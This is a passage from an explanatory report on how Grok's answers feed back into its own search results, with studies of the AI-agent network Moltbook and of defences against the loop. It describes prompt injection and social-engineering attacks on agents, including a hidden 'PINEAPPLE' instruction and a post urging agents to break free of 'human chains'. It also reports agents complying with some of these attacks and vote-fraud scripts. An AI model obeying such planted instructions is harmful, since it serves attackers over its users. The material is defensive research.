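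A claim could also return to X by a longer route. A user could ask Grok about an obscure official and share the answer, Grokipedia could cite that answer, and ChatGPT could cite Grokipedia. If someone then posted ChatGPT's answer on X as independent confirmation of Grok's, Grok could retrieve it. Researchers have observed Grokipedia citing Grok and ChatGPT citing Grokipedia, but nobody has publicly traced a single claim through both steps. Because this return would be indirect, removing the @grok account from Grok's search results would not block it.

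### How much of what Grok reads comes from Grok

There is still no measurement of the share of the material Grok retrieves that Grok wrote or prompted. This is the most important number for the retrieval loop because, in the small model of the loop, it largely determines whether a false claim levels off or takes over. The estimate that Grok wrote about a fifth of the earlier posts in an average thread applies only to thread context. Grokipedia's citations come from a different product and include only the sources it lists.

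SpaceXSI could measure the share from its logs. For a random sample of answers, it could count the texts the model received that were by @grok, those from Grokipedia, and those that quoted or showed an answer by Grok. Posts like "They knew since 2023", which repeat a claim from Grok without naming Grok, would be harder to identify. The company would need to find out when the claim first appeared and whether the person who repeated it had seen Grok's reply. It would also have to calculate the share separately for different subjects, because an overall average would hide cases like Grok's surname.

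Outsiders could get a partial answer by searching X for a sample of questions and counting how many results came from Grok or mentioned it. They would have to guess Grok's search terms, and the posts might be ranked differently in their results. They could also start with the public dashboard that Mantzarlis describes, which lists the posts with the most fact-checking requests, along with the number of requests and Grok's median answer for each. For each post, researchers could collect the individual answers in order and check whether later ones increasingly resemble the first. They would need to control for news coverage, which could make the answers more alike without any feedback.

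## Measurements of Moltbook, a network of AI agents

Moltbook is a discussion site that opened in late January 2026 for AI agents, programs that use a language model to act for their owners with little supervision. The agents post, comment and vote, so most of what an agent reads there comes from other agents, whereas people write most of what Grok can read on X. If reading generated text were enough to make claims reinforce themselves, the effect should be easier to find on Moltbook than on X.

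### How an agent reads and posts

Moltbook works like Reddit, with voting and thousands of topic-based communities. Its agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent active on its owner's computer. The owner installs Moltbook's instructions, and the agent then fetches a checklist from the site at regular intervals, called heartbeats (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, *Form Without Function*, 2026). The checklist includes looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The interval was a few hours at first and 30 minutes from 5 February. Owners also write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, according to 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), a report on the site's security risks.

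Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, and the site is now much quieter than in its first weeks. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) tracked the site until 6 October and found that the number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000, then fell by more than 90%. By October the site received about 10,000 posts a day, and only a few tens of new agents joined daily. The decline began before the sale, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily activity peaked on 11 February. Most studies of Moltbook cover only the early period of high activity.

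### Whether agents change through what they read

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used 290,251 posts from the launch to 8 February to test whether posts were becoming more alike. Judging by the posts' embeddings, the average post hardly changed from day to day, but individual posts stayed far apart. Posts moved closer to their nearest neighbours for about three days, then stopped.

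They also compared the earlier and later posts of each agent with at least ten posts. Most agents changed little, and their changes went in unrelated directions rather than towards the site's average. Votes made no difference either, since an agent's next ten posts were no closer to its recent high-scoring posts than if the scores had been shuffled at random.

The most direct test of influence compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. If that post had influenced the agent, the later posts should resemble it more than the earlier ones did. On average they did not, and the result was about the same for randomly chosen posts the agent had not commented on.

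This is good evidence that agents did not gradually take up each other's subjects, but weaker evidence about whether they picked up single claims. For example, if an agent's posts normally have a similarity of 0.1 to the post it commented on, and one of its next 20 posts repeats that post's claim with a similarity of 0.8, the average for the 20 posts rises only to 0.135. The researchers also removed posts that had appeared more than 1,000 times without variation, so the test leaves out the most extreme repetition on the site.

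Agents rarely answered each other. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, when one agent had commented on another's posts, the other had returned the comment in 3.3% of cases, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found 4.1%, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found 1.1%. Li's figure is probably too low because the dataset held only 11.6% of the comments, and an exchange counts only if the data include both sides.

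The studies report different depths of conversation, but they measured different threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that no comment received a reply in 85.6% of threads, and their median thread had only two commenters. De Marzo and colleagues found no such replies in 13.2% of threads, but counted only threads with at least 25 comments. Short threads give commenters few chances to reply to each other. Even in the longer threads, the deepest chain of replies was typically three levels.

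These findings make a loop through thread context, like the one in Grok's exchange about Hollywood, unlikely. Over 90% of authors never commented under their own posts, so an agent seldom received its earlier words together with someone's reaction to them. The checklist did not include looking for replies until about 1 March.

Corrections were apparently rare too. An automated classifier found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the texts they answered, and found disagreement in only 0.01% of cases. It may have missed some disagreements because it was trained on human debates. Zhang and colleagues classified 7.5% of the responses to attacks as warnings or reports.

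Agents can also resemble each other without influencing each other. The community m/general, the only one named in the examples in Moltbook's instructions, received 63.4% of all posts. The phrase "my human", which many agents used for their owners, also came from the site's files. Like the misleading council report in the Eastmere example, a shared instruction can produce the same text afresh each time.

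De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) found in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* that agents do copy the text in front of them when it is useful for a task. They studied a public wiki that agents used to help each other pass a test.

### Upvotes and the sixfold figure

Attention on Moltbook was very unequal. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that a tenth of posts received 96.64% of the upvotes. Attention was also unequal among songs in the Music Lab and products in simulated shops, but less so. Whether this inequality amplifies anything harmful depends on which posts received the votes.

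Zhang and colleagues studied data covering 27,269 agents over nine days and used pattern matching to flag posts that tried to manipulate agents or exploit systems. The flagged posts had an average score of 309.3, six times the 51.3 of normal posts, and about twice as many comments (8.0 against 3.8). They included the four highest-scoring posts on the site, which had between 585,886 and 730,718 points each. One of those four urged agents to break free from "human chains". The researchers concluded that the site's ranking amplifies adversarial content.

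Those four posts, which together had about 2.77 million points, account for most of the difference. The program flagged 15,915 attacks in posts and comments combined, so at most that many were posts. Without the four, the average attack post would have scored at most 136 points, or 2.6 times as much as a normal post.

The four scores are also probably false. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected posts from the same days and another month, and the most upvotes they found on any post was 7,858. All the posts in their data had 3.2 million upvotes in total. Zhang and colleagues describe a post that contained working code for cheating the vote count by sending 50 requests at once. Three of the four high-scoring posts came from accounts that Li identified as part of a comment farm. Moltbook may have corrected the scores or deleted the posts before Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded them.

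The sixfold figure may therefore mostly reflect vote fraud rather than agents' preferences. Inflated scores can still amplify posts, because a feed ranked by score will show those posts to more agents. Vote fraud is less likely to have distorted the doubling in comments, although fake scores could have brought the posts more readers, and the farm may have written some of the comments.

Votes were a poor sign of quality. The checklist did not include upvoting until about 1 March. Only 0.31% of votes over the whole period to October were downvotes, so other agents' downvotes were unlikely to lower a false post's ranking.

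### Persuasion, hidden instructions and spam

A prompt injection attack hides instructions in text that a model will read, to get the model to follow them as if they came from its user or operator. Fabian Stelzer's haiku trick on Grok 3 was an example. On Moltbook, someone posted an article about agent security with an invisible instruction to reply with "PINEAPPLE" and a username, apparently to find out which agents would obey.

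Social engineering tries to persuade the model through open argument, for instance with an essay saying that an agent should question its safety rules. Zhang and colleagues classified 31.9% of the attacks in their data as social engineering and 3.7% as prompt injection. Most of the rest belonged to a category they call API injection.

They write that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but these percentages count attempts, not successes. Social engineering may be more common because it is easier, and prompt injection may be undercounted because a hidden instruction is harder to detect than an essay. The agents' responses are better evidence of success. Agents complied in 4.9% of their responses to attacks and treated the attack as an interesting philosophical question in 17%. A compliant reply doesn't prove that the agent did anything beyond writing it.

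Estimates of harmful content differ for similar reasons. 10a Labs classified 18.28% of posts from the first 17 days as harmful and 1.48% as malicious, a category that includes scams and stolen passwords. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 27.6% and 7.2% over 40 days. They included comments and labelled each text by its similarity to known examples, while 10a Labs used a language model and had a specialist review the posts the model marked as malicious. The higher figures therefore don't show that the site got worse.

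Coordinated spam is easier to measure. 10a Labs profiled two campaigns that posted in bursts, peaking at about 5,000 posts in one minute, half of what the site now receives in a day. Moltbook requires agents to solve a puzzle before they post, but a person or a language model can solve it and then post by script. De Marzo and colleagues found that spammers had flooded only 0.8% of posts with comments, but those posts held about half of all the comments in the study's dataset.

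A campaign of this size can fill the feed without persuading any agents, and none of these studies tested whether agents that read the spam later repeated it. De Marzo and colleagues warn that misinformation could persist indefinitely and reach every agent through well-connected accounts. They base this on epidemic theory, which assumes that anyone who receives something may pass it on. Li and colleagues found almost no such transmission, and found that the best-connected accounts changed from day to day. However, they had less than two weeks of data, while De Marzo and colleagues had eight months.

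### How much of it came from people

News coverage of Moltbook focused on posts in which agents seemed to claim consciousness, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and declared hostility to humanity. People may have written some of these posts. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered at the time, and that anyone could read the site's database, which held the keys needed to post as those agents.

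Li tried to use the timing of posts to separate autonomous agents from human-influenced ones. An agent left alone wakes at regular intervals, called heartbeats, while a person can prompt it at any moment. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between each agent's posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same mean, give more than 1. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

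Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. 82% of all agents had posted too little to classify.

Li then traced six themes that had gone viral to the first account that posted about each, and compared how common they were before and after a security breach took the site offline at the end of January:

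- Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all started with irregular accounts, and their share of posts fell by more than half after the outage.
- Hostility to humans started with an account in the unclear range, but fell the most, from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%.
- Talk of "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions.
- The origin of claims about a secret language remained unclear.

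No theme started with a clearly autonomous account. Li concludes that the striking posts were mostly performances that people staged through their agents.

The tracing adds little support for that claim, though it may well be right. Li could classify the first account for only four themes, and four classifiable accounts picked at random would have a 51% chance of including no autonomous ones. The falling shares are also ambiguous, because a theme's share shrinks when a site fills with other material, and promotional posts rose from 20.1% to 28% over the same period.

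The timing method probably also undercounts autonomous agents. An agent can post at each heartbeat but does not have to. If it posts at random with probability *p* each time, the coefficient is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at a quarter of its heartbeats scores 0.87, which the method classes as unclear. It would have to post at more than three quarters of them to count as autonomous.

The schedule change on 5 February causes a larger error. An agent that posted at every heartbeat, every four hours for two days and then every half hour for one day, would have a coefficient of variation of 1.17. The method would therefore classify it as human-influenced even though no human intervened.

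Zerhoudi and colleagues, unlike Li, interpreted irregular timing as a sign of scripts. Of the 100 most active agents still running in March, 99 were irregular, but they acted in bursts, with actions often less than a second apart. Zerhoudi and colleagues also counted comments, which Li did not. Both interpretations can be true, since a person may write a script and start it whenever they like.

Li checked the method mainly against data from the outage. Moltbook had reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li takes this to mean that people came back first. But elsewhere the paper attributes a rise in regular accounts after the restart to autonomous agents coming back first.

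The dates are also inconsistent. Li puts the restart on 3 February, 44 hours after a shutdown on the evening of 31 January, but 44 hours after that evening is 2 February. Li and colleagues recorded almost 20,000 active agents that day. This makes it unclear which six hours the comparison covers.

Other evidence of human involvement doesn't depend on heartbeats. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during American and European working hours. This suggests people were at their computers, though an agent also stops posting when its owner closes the laptop it runs on. They also found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents.

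Zerhoudi and colleagues found no bot farms, because almost all of the 106,916 linked X accounts had only one agent. But the typical owner's account had no followers, and 98.8% still had the default picture, so some people may have opened a new X account for each agent.

People clearly had a large part in what happened on Moltbook, but the 54.8% figure is not a reliable estimate of how large. This makes a theme's spread poor evidence of a self-reinforcing feedback loop, since the same few people could have kept the theme going from outside.

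### From Moltbook to Grok

The lack of convergence on Moltbook is only weak evidence that Grok will avoid a feedback loop. Most comments on Moltbook had little to do with the posts above them, and nothing in the checklist required an agent to use what it had read. Grok has to answer a question about a particular post, often from search results that match the question. Models in the closed-loop experiments also had to answer from documents, and they relied heavily on their own earlier articles. Moltbook's agents also follow instructions from thousands of different owners, while a single company instructs the @grok account, so a mistake Grok makes once is more likely to recur.

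Moltbook also can't show how much people on X strengthen the loop by copying Grok's answers, or weaken it by correcting them. The experiment with committed minorities of agents has the same limitation.

The findings on manipulation apply better to X, because flooding and vote fraud change what a feed or search returns no matter who reads it. If Grok searches only for posts with at least 100 likes, a group that can fake 100 likes can get its post into the results. The rates measured on Moltbook do not apply to X, which has its own posting limits and checks for fake accounts.

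Outsiders can also study how an operator's instructions affect agents on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files, identified six changes, and compared behaviour before and after each one. When Moltbook limited what agents could do on their first day, new agents' activity fell by 88%. Another update coincided with a 160% rise in daily posts, but it changed several rules at once, so the cause is uncertain. Nobody outside SpaceXSI can now do the same for Grok, because the company's published prompts are a year old.

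## Defences and how far they have been tested

By Tuesday, the false claim about the Eastmere bridge had reached forty posts and a news article, and Grok repeated it because its search returned them. The operator could have broken this loop when Grok read the posts, when it wrote its answer or when it published one. Other people could have tried to correct or measure the error from outside. How well each defence works depends on what the search returned, so suppose the forty posts consisted of:

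- 4 replies by Grok, including the first one
- 6 posts that quoted Grok or showed a screenshot of its reply
- 24 posts that repeated the claim in other words without mentioning Grok
- 6 objections from people who could find no such inspection.

Researchers have measured one defence, Community Notes, on X itself. They have tested several others in simulations or on other systems, and apparently have not tested some at all.

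### Leaving out the assistant's own posts

If X dropped the @grok account's posts from Grok's search results, four of the forty results would disappear. A stricter filter that also dropped posts quoting Grok would remove up to ten, but it would have to read the text inside screenshots. The 24 paraphrases and the news article would remain, so Grok would probably give the same wrong answer.

Druck and Smith's control runs and the arithmetic model of the retrieval loop both suggest that a complete filter would help if nobody copied the assistant, but copying by users could undo the gain.

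The stricter filter could also do harm, because a correction often has to name what it corrects. The filter would drop a post saying "Grok was wrong about the Eastmere bridge" because it mentions Grok, but would keep the post "They knew since 2023", which copies Grok's claim without mentioning Grok.

Thread context needs different treatment because Grok can't respond sensibly to a reply like "are you sure?" without seeing its earlier answer. The operator could leave the answer in and mark it as the model's own unverified text, but there seems to be no published test of whether this helps.

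### Filters for varied text and for human text

Chen and colleagues tried two filters in their ten-round simulation. The first, meant to prevent repetitive results, measured how many three-word sequences the top five documents shared. If the overlap was above a threshold, the filter removed the document that contributed most to it and added the next one in the ranking, repeating this until the five were varied enough. The second filter ran an AI-text detector down the ranking and kept the first five documents it classified as human-written.

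The diversity filter and the detector both slowed the decline of human text, but neither stopped it. The diversity filter preserved only a little human text, though it maintained or improved the accuracy of the answers. The detector preserved more, and on Natural Questions human text still made up over 30% of the top five results after ten rounds. But answers became less accurate on all four test sets, with a drop of more than 14% on TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues suggest that the detector also threw out useful human documents. Losing generated documents may have reduced accuracy too, since many contained the right answer.

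Neither filter would help much in the Eastmere case. Twenty-four people worded the claim differently, so a filter that compares wording would accept their posts as varied. The detector would at best remove Grok's four replies, which X can already identify.

Detectors also make far more mistakes on altered text than on clean text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors on human and AI texts after changes such as character edits and paraphrasing. At settings that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, detectors flagged up to 98% of altered human texts. All nine also caught fewer AI texts after paraphrasing. On X, each false alarm would hide a real person's post, possibly an eyewitness's, from the assistant.

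Yu and colleagues propose filtering documents before they enter the search index, for instance by flagging fluent text that attributes few of its claims to sources, but they did not test this. Such a filter might well have caught Grok's first reply about the bridge, but it could also flag many of Grok's correct answers, because most of Grok's fact-checks name no source.

### Recognising copies of the same report

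The forty posts are persuasive because they look like forty separate reports. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether language models mistake copies of one story for separate reports. They gave four models false claims about invented people, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge, and presented the claims with and without reports from invented news outlets. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table gives the share they accepted with reports. The note to the model said that all the reports came from a single story.

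| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and the note | Three different wordings | Three wordings and the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted identical copies of a claim somewhat less readily, but it accepted every claim that arrived in three different wordings. Users who paraphrase Grok's reply supply this kind of variety. The note had a strong effect on this model only, but with it the model also rejected every true claim about the invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than a reason to count the reports as one. All four models are small or more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

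Software could also remove copies before they reach the model. Metales and colleagues' first detector, which compared wording, recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that language models had rewritten. Their second detector compared names, dates and numbers, since a later article that adds few new ones is probably a copy. It caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on which model had written them, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports.

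The second detector was much worse at recognising ordinary journalism based on a shared source. It caught only 17% of such articles, because reporters usually add names and figures of their own. The news article about Eastmere, with its quotes from residents, would probably pass as independent.

Metales and colleagues then inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real news articles, ran both detectors, and showed the models one report from each group of copies. When phi4 saw every report, it had accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. Its rate fell to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2. The method does not stop coordinated accounts that each write their own version of a lie from scratch.

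The second detector could make mistakes on X because posts there are much shorter than news articles. It would correctly call "They knew since 2023" a copy of Grok's reply, since the post adds no name or number. But it treats any text on the same subject with no names, dates or numbers as a copy, so it could also flag a post that read "I work for the council and nobody inspected it". If the system then showed only the earliest text in the group, the model would read Grok's wrong reply and miss the denial. The operator would do better to use Grok's replies only to find copies, and keep the replies themselves out of what the model reads.

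Tencent's deployed search assistant, Yuanbao, had a similar problem with dependent sources. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 of its answers that an automatic check had accepted as correct. About a third (33.2%) relied on cited pages that were not independent of each other.

Researchers trained a small model to judge how well an answer's sources support it, then used its scores to train another model to write better answers. According to a separate judge, the share of answers whose main claim had at least two independent sources rose from 31.4% to 61.7%. The documents available to the model were the same before and after, so it must have learned to choose and cite them better. For Eastmere there is no independent source to choose, so the best answer the model could give is that all the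 reports seem to come from one unsupported statement.

### Instructions for writing the answer

Willison recorded the changes xAI made to Grok's prompt in July 2025. They cover only questions about Grok itself and its opinions, and no published test seems to show how well they worked.

A broader instruction could tell the model to treat every retrieved post as somebody's claim. If the model obeyed, hidden instructions such as Fabian Stelzer's haiku trick would fail. But the instruction might change little except the phrasing of an ordinary falsehood. Grok would write that many users say the bridge failed an inspection, which accurately describes the posts but still suggests many sources. In Liu's experiment, hedged repetitions like this seem to have kept a false claim circulating.

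Grok could also decline to answer when it has few sources, as it currently does for only about 2% of the posts that users ask it to check. The rule would have to count independent sources, because Grok had 41 texts on Tuesday and a rule that counted texts would not have applied.

Metales and colleagues simulated a rule of this kind, which accepted a claim once it had appeared in two apparently separate groups of reports. The rule still accepted 57% of the copied lies. Each lie had ten copies, and the detector missed 8% of copies, so the chance that at least one copy looked like a new source was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. An attacker could raise this chance by sending more copies. The rule also rejected half the true claims, because they had only one source.

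### Checks, labels and limits on posting

The error would have been easiest to stop on Monday morning, before anyone copied it. Grok had relied on a council report about a bridge in another town. A second model could have compared the draft reply with the report and detected the different name. This check would lengthen Grok's usual delay of about a minute, but perhaps not by much.

A stricter check could block many good answers. A system that held back every answer lacking a valid citation, a second source or independent sources would have withheld 112 (44%) of Yuanbao's 256 correct answers. Zhao and colleagues used their judge for training, not to decide what to publish. A check only for mismatches between the reply and its source should withhold fewer answers, though it would miss errors in the source itself.

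Labels are meant to help people and software recognise AI text later. Readers can already see the @grok name on a reply, but a program that finds the text on another website may not see it. The operator could attach machine-readable information to each post, or use a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that suitable software can detect. A screenshot loses the attached information, and a person who restates the post as "They knew since 2023" passes on neither that information nor the watermark. Yu and colleagues point out that marking individual documents does not address the combined effect of many AI documents on a ranking.

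The number of labels on a platform is a poor measure of how much of its AI material it has identified. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but found it unclear whether this covered all the AI-generated videos on the platform.

Limiting how often the assistant replies would reduce its share of what it later reads. Besides restricting Grok to paying users at busy times, X could have it answer only once under each post and direct later users to that answer. This would have prevented many of the near-duplicate replies under Gavin Newsom's post. But if the single answer were wrong, everyone who asked would see it. In Eastmere, the limit might cut Grok's four replies to one without affecting the paraphrases.

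Deleting a wrong reply has the same weakness, since the jokes remained after Grok's Hitler posts were deleted. A public correction under the original reply seems better because later searches can find it and users can quote it. X could also notify people who had quoted or viewed the reply. This might reach some people who repeated the claim without mentioning Grok, but no published evidence shows how many would correct their posts.

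### Community Notes

Community Notes lets X's users attach corrections to other people's posts. A contributor writes a note, others rate it, and X displays it if its helpfulness score is high enough. The notes do not come from Grok, so they can correct its mistakes if their writers have not relied on its answers.

Most posts that people doubt never display a Community Note. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts, excluding replies, that users had asked Grok to check. Contributors had written notes on 15.6% of them, but only 3.3% displayed one. Among posts that Grok judged false, 7% displayed a note. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, and 82.7% appeared within a day.

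Notes appear much less often on replies. Of 5,384 replies that users had questioned, only one displayed a note. Grok's answers are also replies, so its first post about the bridge would be unlikely to get one. The post by the account with a large following has a better chance. If users asked Grok about that post at noon and a note took the usual seven hours, the note would appear at about the time the local news site published its article. The note would help Grok on Tuesday only if the search returned it along with the post.

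Community Notes also can't publicly confirm that a post is true. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes saying that questioned posts were accurate, and X's rules prevented all of them from appearing. If the council posted that nobody had inspected the bridge in 2023, most users would not see a note supporting the post.

### Audits and access to logs

Accuracy can stay steady while AI text fills the search results, as it did in Yu and colleagues' experiment, so auditors need other measures too. They could ask the same questions every month and record the three figures Yu and colleagues use: the AI-written share of the available documents, of the retrieved documents (exposure contamination) and of the cited documents. A rise in the second or third figure would be a warning even if the answers were still correct.

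For a platform assistant, the auditor should also record the share of texts the assistant wrote, though this alone understates the assistant's influence. In Eastmere, Grok wrote 4 of the 41 texts (10%), but its first reply prompted all the others. Outsiders would need detectors to identify other AI text. Despite detection errors, they could follow a trend if the error rate stayed the same, which is doubtful while both AI models and people's writing are changing.

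Outsiders need data from X for this. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the European Commission found X had imposed tight quotas on researchers and blocked them from scraping (automatically collecting) public data. The decision enforced the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X agreed in July to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop prohibiting them from scraping it.

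X has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes and must then submit an external audit of them. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures.

Public data would not show researchers what Grok had read. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) describes rules that give qualified researchers access to large platforms' internal data to study systemic risks. That data might include Grok's search logs, but this could depend on whether Grok legally counts as part of X.

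In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in its yearly risk assessments. She found that three of X's annual reports did not mention Grok as a risk. If the Commission took the same view, it could ask X to assess the retrieval loop along with Grok's other risks.

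The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) concentrates on illegal content, such as manipulated sexual images, and does not mention Grok reading its own output. According to PPC Land, the investigation also covers X's switch to a recommender based on Grok. This part is more relevant to the feedback loop, because such a recommender could affect how many people see and repeat Grok's replies. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

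### The cost of ignoring X

Grok could avoid most of these problems by not searching X, but it would then miss a lot of breaking news. In the first hour after a bridge collapses, for example, posts by people nearby may be the only source. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, search in general raised current models' accuracy in checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. Dropping only X should reduce accuracy by less than that on subjects that news sites and official pages cover well.

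Grok could keep using X but read more carefully, by opening the pages that posts link to. In the same study, 6.4% of answers based only on search snippets were out of date, compared with 1.3% of those that cited a page the model had opened. Opening pages takes time and would not have exposed the mistake in the Eastmere news article, but it could reveal that a publisher has since corrected an article.

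The operator could also vary the rules by question. Posts from passers-by are useful evidence of when the bridge fell or which roads are closed, and Grok would lose a lot by ignoring them. But they are poor evidence of whether the council inspected the bridge in 2023. For that question, Grok could require an inspection record or a statement from the council. Until it found one, it could answer that it had found no record for this bridge.
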